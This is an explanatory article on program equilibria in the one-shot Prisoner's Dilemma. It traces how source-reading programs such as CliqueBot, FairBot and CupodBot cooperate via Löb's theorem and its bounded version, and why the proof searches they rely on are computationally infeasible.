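# The computational cost of provability-based program equilibria and the cheaper alternatives

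## What is a program equilibrium, and how can programs cooperate by proof?

In game theory, a program equilibrium is a stable outcome of a game in which the players submit computer programs to choose for them, and each program can read the other programs' source code before it chooses. The idea attracts interest mainly because it gives players a stable way to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which they don't have when they choose directly. The most flexible of the cooperating programs search for mathematical proofs about each other. That search can take far more computation than any machine has, so researchers have looked for ways to search with less computation and for programs that don't use proofs.

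### The dilemma and the program game

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs, with Row's number first:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Howard gives three arguments for defecting. First, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Second, defecting guarantees at least 1, while cooperating might yield 0. The third, which Howard thought the most powerful, is that defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does.

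In 1966, Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperation instead. Two fully rational players in the same position will reason the same way and make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each, and both players should cooperate. Howard called this "clearly an unusual argument!" and declined to settle whether it works for people. He replaced the people with programs, because a player can then check whether its opponent reasons the same way. This idea came from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads (a Gödel number is an integer that encodes a program).

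In the program game, player 1 submits a program A and player 2 submits a program B. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns C or D. These outputs are the moves in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and each player receives their own program's payoff. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term and its general definition. Programs (p₁, …, pₙ) form a program equilibrium if no player i could earn strictly more by switching to another program p′ᵢ while everyone else's program stays the same. In other words, it's a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

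The payoff table hasn't changed, and D still beats C against any fixed move. But the dominance argument no longer applies, because the opponent's move can depend on which program you submitted.

Two trivial programs are useful for comparison. CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium because no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. Letting programs read each other's source code therefore adds better equilibria but doesn't remove mutual defection.

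### Cooperating with copies

The oldest program that reaches mutual cooperation compares texts:

```
CliqueBot(opponent's code):
    if opponent's code = my code: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

A CliqueBot earns 2 against another CliqueBot. CliqueBot defects against any other program, which therefore earns at most 1. Neither player gains by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

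People have found this program several times. R. P. McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 article. Howard, who learned of McAfee's result only as his own paper was going to print, called it MIRROR. Tennenholtz wrote it in a small loop-free language, where every program halts, as a test of whether the two submitted files are equal. The name CliqueBot comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

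A program can contain its own text, even though a copy inside the program would seem to need a further copy inside itself. Howard does this by writing a set of instructions and then repeating them in quotation marks. The instructions check whether the opponent's text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. Programmers call this technique quining, and Howard's version takes 37 lines of BASIC. He also calculated that if five CliqueBots and five DefectBots all play each other once, each CliqueBot collects 13 points and each DefectBot 9.

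Tennenholtz extended the method to any game with any number of players. Everyone submits the same program, which plays an agreed profile of strategies if all the texts match and otherwise punishes the deviator with the lowest payoff the others can force. This gives a folk theorem like those already known for repeated games. Program equilibria can reach every feasible payoff profile that gives each player at least their punishment payoff.

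Comparing two files takes almost no time and is enough to make cooperation stable, but it requires the programs to match exactly. Howard pointed out that adding spaces to one line of his program would produce a second program that works just as well but defects against the first. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on program equilibrium, gave another example in an interview with Filan, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", the other writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate", and the two programs defect against each other. Players can avoid this if they can talk beforehand and agree on the exact text, but those who write their programs separately usually can't.

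As a patch, Howard imagined programs that compare only the subroutine they use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the rest of their code can differ. Another patch is to give a program a list of acceptable opponents. Barasz and colleagues object that somebody outside the program has to do all the reasoning about which opponents belong on the list. They wanted a program that could work out for itself whether to cooperate with an unfamiliar program.

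### Running the opponent

The obvious way to find out what a program will do is to run it. A simple program built on this idea passes its own source code to the opponent, runs the opponent on that input, and returns whatever the opponent returns. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. Spaces and comments in the opponent's code make no difference. Whenever the program gives an answer, it matches the opponent's, so no opponent can exploit it.

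If this program plays a copy of itself, each program has to run the other to choose a move. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. No run ever returns a move to copy, so neither program halts. Howard noticed this "infinite regress" in 1988 as the first difficulty with what otherwise looked like an easy way to win his tournament.

Adding a time limit doesn't make simulation lead to cooperation. Suppose the program simulates its opponent for at most N steps and defects if it has no answer by then. Two copies with the same N both time out and defect, because neither can finish within N steps a simulation of the other's whole run, which itself includes a simulation. If one copy has a larger N, it correctly predicts that the other will time out and defect, so it defects too. Howard described a population in which slow programs cooperate with a fast forecaster, but they do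 so by recognising its code from a stored listing, which is text comparison again.

The copying program has no way to end the regress of simulations. A later design, grounded FairBot, ends it by cooperating outright with some small probability and simulating its opponent the rest of the time. The older solution is to prove something about the opponent instead of running it. A proof about what a program does can be much shorter than the program's run, and it can exist even when step-by-step simulation would never end.

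### FairBot

The proof-based program looks like this:

```
FairBot(opponent's code):
    if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

The proofs are written in a fixed formal system. Barasz and colleagues use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs once numbers encode the programs.

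The idea started on the forum LessWrong, where a user called cousin_it (2010) posed two puzzles in *AI cooperation in practice*. The easy one was to work out what a program returns if it checks every proof up to some enormous length, returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and returns 0 otherwise. In the harder one, two programs read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that both return the same value. Cousin_it thought the answers were 1 and mutual cooperation, but had studied the subject for only four days and warned that the proof might well be wrong. LaVictoire, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (a 2013 post announcing a paper he co-wrote under the same title), traces FairBot to the program in the second puzzle, though today's FairBot looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates. The paper credits the theorem that two FairBots cooperate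 to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, a property Barasz and colleagues call being unexploitable. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, whose cooperation is trivial to prove, and so earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting.

FairBot's behavior against itself is much less clear. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so each one's choice depends on the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but a theorem of logic determines which one occurs.

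### Löb's theorem and the argument for cooperation

Write □P for the statement "PA has a proof of P", and PA ⊢ P for the fact that PA proves P. Löb's theorem is then:

If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if the system proves "if P is provable, then P", it proves P. A system of this kind therefore can't prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved. PA can prove the sentence "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself, even though the sentence seems safe to accept for anyone who trusts PA.

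The short proof relies on the diagonal lemma, the counterpart of quining in logic, which lets one build sentences that refer to their own provability.

1. Build a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → P). Roughly, L reads "if I am provable, then P".
2. Suppose L has a proof. Then □L → P has one too, by line 1. PA can also verify the proof of L mechanically, so □L has a proof. Together these yield a proof of P. PA can follow all of this reasoning, so it proves □L → □P.
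3. By assumption PA proves □P → P. Chaining this with line 2 gives □L → P.
4. But □L → P is just what L amounts to, so PA proves L. It follows that PA proves □L, and with line 3 it proves P.

Cousin_it's easy puzzle is Löb's theorem written as a program. Let P be "the program returns 1". It is clear from the code that if there is a proof of P, the program returns 1, which is □P → P. By the theorem, P is then provable, so the search finds a proof and the program returns 1. Cousin_it's write-up on the LessWrong wiki gives the same argument in twelve steps, with a limit on proof length wherever the word "provable" occurs.

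For two FairBots, let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Barasz and colleagues keep the two programs distinct so that nothing in the argument depends on their being copies. PA proves each of these lines:

```
(1)  □A → B   and   □B → A          from the two programs' code
(2)  (□A and □B) → (A and B)        from (1)
(3)  □(A and B) → (□A and □B)       a proof of both is a proof of each
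(4)  □(A and B) → (A and B)         from (3) and (2)
(5)  A and B                        from (4), by Löb's theorem
```

Since PA proves A and proves B, each FairBot has the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The same reasoning doesn't prove mutual defection, because the two actions aren't symmetric in FairBot's code. FairBot cooperates when a proof exists and defects when none does, so to prove that FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that something is unprovable. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that even one statement has no proof amounts to proving that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't do that unless it is inconsistent. As LaVictoire puts it, a short proof that one program cooperates leads to a short proof that the other does, but nothing similar is true of defection.

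Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium. To earn more than 2 against FairBot, a program would have to defect while FairBot cooperates, and FairBot is unexploitable. CliqueBot gives the same guarantee, but FairBot cooperates with far more programs. The five-line argument for cooperation uses no fact about either program except line (1), so it works for FairBots that are written in different programming languages or that have different spacing and comments. It even works for FairBots that search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything that some common system proves, and that common system is strong enough for the five-line argument.

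### A FairBot that can run

As written, though, FairBot can't be run, because the condition "there is a proof" has no length limit. A program can go through the proofs of PA one by one and stop when it finds the one it needs, but if no such proof exists, it searches forever and never reaches the line that returns D. This would happen against DefectBot. A cleverer program wouldn't solve the problem, because no algorithm can tell, for every statement, whether PA proves it.

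In the theorems of Barasz and colleagues, the "agents" are formulas of arithmetic, and an agent cooperates if its formula is true, whether or not any machine could determine this. They chose this setting because proofs about actual algorithms are messier and depend on "delicate bounds" on proof length. They call the substitution a "bait-and-switch", but justify it on the grounds that versions of Löb's theorem exist for proofs of limited length. They also describe a program that someone could actually write, which searches all proofs up to length N, cooperates if it finds the required proof, and defects otherwise. This program always halts, and two such programs cooperate with each other "if N is large enough".

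They don't work out how large that is. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a draft that cousin_it posted in 2012, goes only a little further. It states that some computable function gives a sufficient limit, but not how fast the function grows. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) addresses the problem more thoroughly, with a version of Löb's theorem for systems that have limited memory and speed.

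The size of N matters because the simplest search tries every string of symbols up to that length, and the number of strings grows exponentially with N. In the comments under the 2010 post, cousin_it guessed that the proof would be about 10,000 long, which would mean trying some 2^10000 candidates. Another commenter put the longest feasible search at a length of about 50 on a home computer, 100 for a worldwide distributed effort, and 500 for a computer the size of the universe. These were guesses, and nobody in the thread had written the proof out in full. But if they are even roughly right, a FairBot that halts is no more usable than one that doesn't. Whether a bounded FairBot can be run in practice depends on how long a proof two of them need to cooperate and how much computation it takes to find one.

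## How long must a proof of mutual cooperation be?

With a proof budget of k characters, the FairBot that always halts looks like this:

```
FairBot_k(opponent's code):
    search all strings of at most k characters for a proof
        that the opponent cooperates with FairBot_k
    if the search finds one: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

Bounded provability, written □ₖP, means that P has a proof of at most k characters in a fixed formal system S, such as PA or an extension of it. A FairBot with k = 10 defects even against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because 10 characters are too few to prove anything about CooperateBot's code.

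Most people expect two bounded FairBots to defect against each other. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After a few minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out. They usually reasoned that FairBot would have to prove that its copy proves that FairBot proves, and so on, and that no finite proof could contain this regress.

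Specialists who knew Löb's theorem expected cooperation but had no proof. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Andrew Critch recalled being a little suspicious of them, since "sometimes, things are hard to write up because they're false." He then wrote up a proof himself.

### The bounded version of Löb's theorem

Critch (2016) called the result the parametric bounded Löb theorem. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019).

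Let p(k) be a sentence with a slot for a number k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". Let f be an increasing computable function, and write □[f(k)] when the length limit is f(k). Suppose that S proves, in a single proof covering every k above some k₁,

□[f(k)] p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a threshold k̂ such that S proves p(k) for every k > k̂, again in a single proof.

For two copies of FairBot_k, let f(k) = k. If "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and FairBot_k cooperates. S can prove this implication from the code, so the premise holds and the two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

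The function f allows slack between the length of the proof that S supposes to exist and the budget. Critch and colleagues need this slack for CIMCIC, a variant of FairBot that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, so does my opponent". A proof that both programs cooperate takes a few more lines to become a proof of that conditional, so they set f(k) to half of k, leaving the rest for the extra lines.

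The theorem also requires f(k) to grow fast enough. If verifying a proof of length ℓ inside S takes only a fixed multiple of ℓ characters, then f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of lg k, the base-2 logarithm of k. Critch and colleagues' definition requires only that f(k) exceed some constant multiple of lg k. This is too weak because, with a small enough multiple, f(k) characters would be too few even to write out p(k) for most values of k, and the theorem would be false.

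### What each step of a proof costs

The unbounded proof of Löb's theorem combines proofs and uses statements about their existence without regard to length. In the bounded version, each of these steps adds characters, and the proof works only if the total stays within f(k).

If P → Q has a proof of a characters and P has a proof of b characters, then writing one proof after the other and adding the line Q gives a proof of Q. Its length is a + b plus the length of Q. If Q mentions the number k, writing Q takes a constant plus a multiple of lg k characters, because k has about lg k binary digits.

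**Specialising a general proof.** If S proves "for all k, φ(k)" in N characters, it can prove φ(k) for a particular k by adding a line that substitutes that number for the variable. This again takes a constant plus a multiple of lg k characters. All the logarithmic terms in the theorem come from writing out k like this. Critch assumes that S allows abbreviations in the middle of a proof, which avoids copying long expressions repeatedly.

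**Proving that a proof exists.** If P has a proof of ℓ characters, S can also prove □[ℓ] P by checking that proof line by line. This second proof is longer, and the expansion function E(ℓ) bounds its length. In the 2019 version, E can be any increasing computable function, and f(k) must then grow faster than E applied to any multiple of lg k. Critch and colleagues use the simpler bound E(ℓ) = e\*·ℓ for some constant e\*, arguing that realistic proof systems can check a proof in linear time.

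### The proof

First choose a function g that lies between the logarithm and f. It has to outgrow every multiple of lg k, while g(k) + E(g(k)) has to stay well below f(k). For FairBot, where f(k) = k and E(ℓ) = e\*·ℓ, a fixed fraction of k such as k/(3e\*) will do. The steps then follow the unbounded proof:

1. Build a sentence ψ(k) for which S proves, in one proof covering every k, that ψ(k) ↔ (□[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k)). Roughly, ψ(k) reads "if I have a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
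2. Suppose ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters. Specialise line 1 to this k and combine it with that proof. This gives a proof of □[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k), at an extra cost of a constant plus a multiple of lg k.
3. Since ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, □[g(k)] ψ(k) has a proof of at most E(g(k)) characters.
4. Combine lines 2 and 3 into a proof of p(k). Its length is at most g(k) + E(g(k)) plus a constant and a multiple of lg k, which is less than f(k) once k is large. S can follow this reasoning, so it proves □[g(k)] ψ(k) → □[f(k)] p(k) for all large k.
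5. By the premise, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k). Chaining this with line 4 gives □[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k), which is just what ψ(k) amounts to. So S proves ψ(k) for all large k, in one proof of some fixed length N.
6. Specialise that proof to a particular k. Now ψ(k) has a proof of N characters plus a multiple of lg k, which is less than g(k) once k is large. S can verify this too, so it proves □[g(k)] ψ(k), and line 5 gives p(k).

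Line 1 uses what Critch calls the parametric diagonal lemma. The ordinary lemma would give a separate self-referential sentence for each value of k, and S couldn't cover them all in a single proof. The parametric lemma gives a single formula ψ with k as a free variable, so one proof of fixed length works for every budget, as line 6 requires.

The regress that worried Critch's audiences never starts, because ψ(k) refers to its own provability directly.

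The theorem also applies to defection. Critch and colleagues study CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", which defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. Two CupodBots defect against each other once k is large, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. The theorem applies because a short proof that both defect would make them both defect.

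### A short proof with an unknown constant

The argument ends with a single proof in S that covers every k above k̂. Specialising it to a particular k takes a constant plus a multiple of lg k characters, so doubling the budget adds only a fixed number of characters to the proof that FairBot needs. The budget soon exceeds the proof's length, and the logarithmic term is never the obstacle for large k.

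The constant is a bigger problem, because Critch proves that a threshold exists without calculating it. Line 6 above requires N characters to fit into g(k) = k/(3e\*), so the argument works only for budgets above roughly 3e\*·N. With invented values of N = 100,000 and e\* = 10, that would be 3 million characters. The real N has to include everything that S proves along the way: the construction of ψ, the facts about the programs' code, and the general rule that S can verify its own proofs at a cost of at most E(ℓ). A threshold calculated this way would only be sufficient, since two FairBots might start cooperating at a smaller budget if there is a shorter proof.

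None of these papers gives a number for k̂. Critch and colleagues ask what two CupodBots do when k = 10¹², but their answer is a theorem about "large" k, and they don't show that 10¹² is large enough. They say a proof that DefectBot defects shouldn't take more than a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, but this is a loose upper limit for a much easier statement, which they think a hardworking undergraduate could prove in full by hand.

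Their open problems include finding concrete proof lengths. One is to develop a bounded version of provability logic that tracks the proof length needed at every step. Another is to extend an existing Haskell program, which works out what unbounded proof-based programs do against each other, so that it also returns the proof length each search needs. Cousin_it's 2010 figure of about 10,000 is still a guess.

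### Programs with different code and different budgets

So far both players have submitted the same FairBot with the same budget. People who write their programs separately won't choose the same k, and a large difference causes a new problem. Suppose one FairBot has a budget of a million characters, and its opponent's budget is a number with ten million digits, written out in the opponent's code. The first FairBot can't prove anything about its opponent, because just writing down a sentence about it would take more than a million characters.

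Critch solves this by letting the limit on proof length grow with the length of the opponent's code. Let G be an increasing function, and set the limit at k + G(length of the opponent's code) characters. A program A_k is G-fair if S can prove, for every k and every opponent, that A_k cooperates with the opponent whenever there is a proof within this limit that the opponent cooperates with A_k. A FairBot that searches up to this limit is G-fair, and so is any other program that always cooperates when it finds such a proof.

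If G grows fast enough, then for any two G-fair programs A and B there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate for all m and n above r. The proof applies the bounded Löb theorem to the sentence "for all m and n above k, A_m and B_n cooperate". If this sentence has a proof of f(k) characters, specialising it to particular values of m and n adds multiples of lg m and lg n. The budget of A_m is larger than k, so it covers f(k) and the lg m term. The lg n term fits within the allowance G, because the opponent's code contains the number n. A short enough proof therefore exists for A_m to cooperate, and the same reasoning applies to B_n. So if the sentence has a proof of f(k) characters, it is true, which is the premise the theorem requires.

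CliqueBot has nothing comparable, since it defects against any program whose text differs from its own. But the threshold r depends on which two programs meet. The constant in the proof includes the length of the argument that each program is G-fair, which depends on how clearly the program is written. Critch and colleagues call this rewarding legible cooperation, and note that a FairBot defects against a cooperator whose "spaghetti code" it can't analyse within its budget. Since nobody has computed r even for two plain FairBots, a player can't know in advance what budget will be enough against an unfamiliar program.

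### A fully specified proof system

Critch's proof assumes that S has certain properties, including a suitable expansion function, but doesn't fix a particular system. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses PA with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, for the two actions, and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. It measures a proof's length in symbols, counting those in every formula in play at each step.

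They also formalized the theory in Lean 4, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. As far as they know, nobody had done this before for programs with bounded budgets. Language models wrote most of the code, which has about 159,000 lines, but the kernel checks all the proofs, so readers who trust the kernel and the underlying logic library need to check only ten definitions by hand.

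Around 96,000 of the lines prove that S can verify each of its own proofs with a proof of bounded length. Critch and colleagues had assumed a linear bound. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker one for their system, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough for the bounded Löb theorem. It is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs whose length is a power of lg k, and the 16th power of such a length is still far below k.

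The budgets required can be very large, though. If the bound were exactly ℓ¹⁶ and the proof to be expanded had only lg k symbols, the expanded proof would fit within k symbols only for k above about 2¹⁰⁸, or 3 × 10³². This threshold limits what this version of the argument can guarantee, and a tighter bound would lower it. The formalisation makes Critch's theorem far more certain, but with a threshold this large, it doesn't bring a usable value of k̂ any closer.

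Duclaux and colleagues don't compute their thresholds either. Many of their results use Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that any statement true in every model of S has a proof in S, but doesn't give the proof's length. They leave the threshold uncomputed even for FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot. Results that depend on a proof search failing need no threshold, because a false statement has no proof of any length. For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot at every budget.

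### FairBot against CupodBot

FairBot and CupodBot are mirror images, because swapping C and D throughout the code of one gives the other. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet, but left the question open. The conjecture would follow if the two had to choose opposite actions, because FairBot never cooperates with a defector. The symmetry doesn't guarantee this, because the letters C and D don't swap inside the proof checker. A proof about cooperation could therefore have a slightly different length from its mirror image about defection, and one search could succeed where the mirrored search failed.

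Duclaux and colleagues designed their system to remove this asymmetry. Nothing in S distinguishes c_C from c_D, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. A sentence in arithmetic refers to a program by a code number, and the swap leaves an ordinary numeral unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program with an expression that contains the constants, so that the swap turns FairBot's name into CupodBot's.

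Swapping C and D everywhere in the match gives the same match with the players exchanged, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. With the standard payoffs, FairBot earns 3 and CupodBot earns 0. This result holds for every k, but only for systems with this symmetry.

FairBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that FairBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither program finds a proof at any budget.

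### When a program has to prove that a search fails

CupodBot cooperates only because its search fails, and proving that a search failed can require a long proof. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find such a proof, since it would then cooperate and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof in S of k symbols or fewer shows that it defects. S therefore can't always prove within k symbols that a search limited to k symbols failed.

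This leaves some matches undecided, such as FairBot against CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. For FairBot to cooperate in return, it has to prove within k symbols that a search with the same budget k fails. The theorem about G-fair programs doesn't help, because S can't prove for all k at once that the search fails. If it could, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

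For a single value of k, the question is about the length of consistency proofs. Con(n) is the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S proves Con(n) for each particular n, since that is a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. According to Duclaux and colleagues, whether about n symbols are enough is an open question. If FairBot could prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, S would have a proof of roughly k symbols that it contains no contradiction of roughly k symbols. Showing that the two cooperate would therefore also settle the open question. A FairBot with a far larger budget than its opponent would avoid the difficulty, because it could check the opponent's whole search.

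Duclaux and colleagues' full table of outcomes covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program against itself. They determine the outcome of 69. The other nine, which all involve FairBot or CIMCIC, depend on whether short consistency proofs of this kind exist. If they don't, FairBot or CIMCIC defects against a cooperating opponent in each of the nine pairs.

The same difficulty affects PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to improve on FairBot by defecting against CooperateBot. The bounded version cooperates if it finds proofs that its opponent cooperates with it and also defects against DefectBot. A FairBot defects against DefectBot only because its search fails, so PrudentBot has to prove a failure before it can cooperate with FairBot. With a shared budget k, the outcomes for large k are:

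| Pair | If S has no short enough proof of the failure | If S has one |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot, CupodTrollBot | D, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot, FairBot | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot, PrudentBot | D, D | C, C |

With unlimited searches, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself because Barasz and colleagues let it run its second search in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. With budgets, if PrudentBot ran its second search in S plus the axiom that S is consistent, it could prove FairBot's failure against DefectBot in a constant plus a multiple of lg k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget, but that follows from their decision to give every program the same S.

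Duclaux and colleagues reach all these outcomes by proving what the programs would do, without running the searches. They call running them computationally impractical, although the searches are finite and a machine could in principle complete them.

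## Why does finding the proof cost so much?

Checking a proof takes little computation. In the kind of proof system that *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* describes, most lines either are axioms or follow from two earlier lines. For example, after P and "if P, then Q", the proof may continue with Q. If each line lists the earlier lines it uses, the checker looks them up and compares strings of symbols, which takes time proportional to their length. A laptop would probably check a million-character proof in about a second. Even an inefficient checker needs only polynomial time, meaning its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the proof's length.

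FairBot has to find the proof before it can check it. In Critch and colleagues' pseudocode, it goes through strings of symbols in alphabetical order and passes each one to a proof checker. They call this method "terribly inefficient" and chose it to keep the analysis simple.

### Counting the candidates

If proofs use 64 different symbols, there are 64²⁰⁰, or about 10³⁶¹, strings of 200 characters. A machine that had checked 10¹⁸ strings every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵ by now, which is enough to cover every string of 19 characters but not every string of 20. Making the machine 64 times as fast would increase the length it could cover by only one character.

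No string of 19 characters can be the proof, because a proof has to include its own conclusion and the sentence FairBot tries to prove is longer than that. In Critch and colleagues' notation, which calls FairBot DUPOC, the sentence is `opp(DUPOC_k.source) == C`, which has 24 characters including spaces. It would be much longer in Duclaux and colleagues' system, which can describe programs only in the language of arithmetic.

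Nearly all these strings are gibberish, and a better search would build only lines that follow from earlier ones. This leaves far fewer candidates, but their number still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the search has ten reasonable choices for each new line, there are 10⁵⁰ candidate proofs of 50 lines.

### Gödel's question

In March 1956, Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that takes a formula of first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists", in which PA is written) and a number n, and decides whether the formula has a proof of n symbols. He asked how fast the running time of the best such machine grows with n. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, the machine could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, because they could pick an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking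 more about the question. He considered such slow growth entirely possible.

FairBot applies the same rule when it sets a budget k and treats a failed search as final. If a machine could search for proofs of up to n characters in n² steps, a budget of a million characters would take 10¹² steps, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps per second, and proof-based cooperation would be practical.

Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a formula has a proof of at most k symbols, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. Samuel Buss (1995) proved in *On Gödel's Theorems on Lengths of Proofs II* that this question is NP-complete, even in propositional logic, whose only logical symbols are connectives such as "and" and "not". A polynomial-time method for it would therefore give polynomial-time methods for every question in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for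 which a machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. These include thousands of scheduling, packing and routing problems that people have tried to solve efficiently for decades. Whether such methods exist is the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

Buss's result assumes that the input gives k in unary, as a row of k strokes. The input is then at least k symbols long, so a checker can read a proof of k symbols in time polynomial in the length of the input. FairBot's code gives k in ordinary digits. If k is 10¹², it takes up only 13 characters, and a proof within that limit can be billions of times longer than the program searching for it.

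When k is written in digits, mathematicians can prove, without settling P versus NP, that no polynomial-time method exists. Some questions have solutions that may be exponentially longer than the question itself but are easy to check once written down. For any such question, the sentence "this question has a solution" is short. If the sentence is true, S has a proof of it that writes out the solution and checks it, and a bound on the proof's length takes only a few digits to write. If the sentence is false, S has no proof of it, because S proves only true statements. A fast method for deciding bounded provability would therefore answer all such questions quickly, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

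These results describe the worst case. FairBot has to answer only one question about each opponent, and many of these questions may be easy. But anyone can write a short opponent program that cooperates only if some hard puzzle has a solution.

### Refusing costs more than cooperating

Suppose FairBot tries all the strings of one character, then all those of two, and so on. If the shortest proof that the opponent cooperates has ℓ characters, FairBot finds it after trying about 64^ℓ strings, whatever its budget. In true dictionary order, FairBot would have to try every string of up to k characters beginning with "a" before any beginning with "b", so a larger budget would make even cooperation slower.

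FairBot must check every string of up to k characters before it defects. If k is 1,000, it cooperates after about 10³⁶¹ strings when the shortest proof has 200 characters, but defects only after about 10¹⁸⁰⁶. It runs this full search even against DefectBot, the simplest defector, because a false statement has no proof at which the search could stop.

Since nobody knows the threshold k̂ above which two FairBots cooperate, a cautious player has good reason to choose a large proof budget k. A larger budget adds no computation against an opponent with a short proof of cooperation, but each extra character in the budget makes every refusal take 64 times as long.

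The allowance for unfamiliar opponents has a similar effect. Critch's theorem covers G-fair programs, which extend their search according to the length ℓ of the opponent's code. It requires this allowance, G(ℓ), to exceed 6f(2^ℓ) for a suitable function f. If checking proofs takes as little computation as he expects, f can be the square of the base-2 logarithm, so the allowance has to exceed 6ℓ². For an opponent of 1,000 characters, that is 6 million characters on top of k. If someone padded DefectBot with useless comments, FairBot would search millions of characters further before defecting.

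CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so it has to exhaust its search budget before it cooperates, even with CooperateBot.

Replacing the proof budget with a time limit doesn't help. In one hour, a computer that checks a billion strings per second can check every string of six characters. A proof of cooperation is longer than that, so a FairBot that gave up after an hour would defect against everyone. If the limit is long enough to find the proof, FairBot also has to search for a long time before it defects. Two FairBots find the proof before they reach the limit, but their cooperation is stable only because each would defect against a defector. On a real machine, FairBot would still be searching when the players needed a move.

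### Searching for a proof of defection as well

One remedy is to search in parallel for a proof that the opponent cooperates and a proof that it defects, and to stop when either is found. This works well against DefectBot. The proof that DefectBot defects is about as short as the proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so defecting against DefectBot takes no more computation than cooperating with CooperateBot.

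The argument that two FairBots cooperate requires S to prove that FairBot cooperates whenever there is a proof of cooperation within the budget. With the second search, however, this holds only if no shorter proof of defection comes first. Both proofs could exist only if S were inconsistent, but S can't rule that out for all budgets at once without proving its own consistency. The premise of the bounded Löb theorem therefore fails, and the theorem no longer shows that two copies cooperate.

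A player can handle DefectBot without this side effect by running the opponent for a fixed number of steps before the proof search starts, and defecting if the opponent returns D. S can easily prove that a copy of the program won't finish within those steps, so the argument for cooperation still holds.

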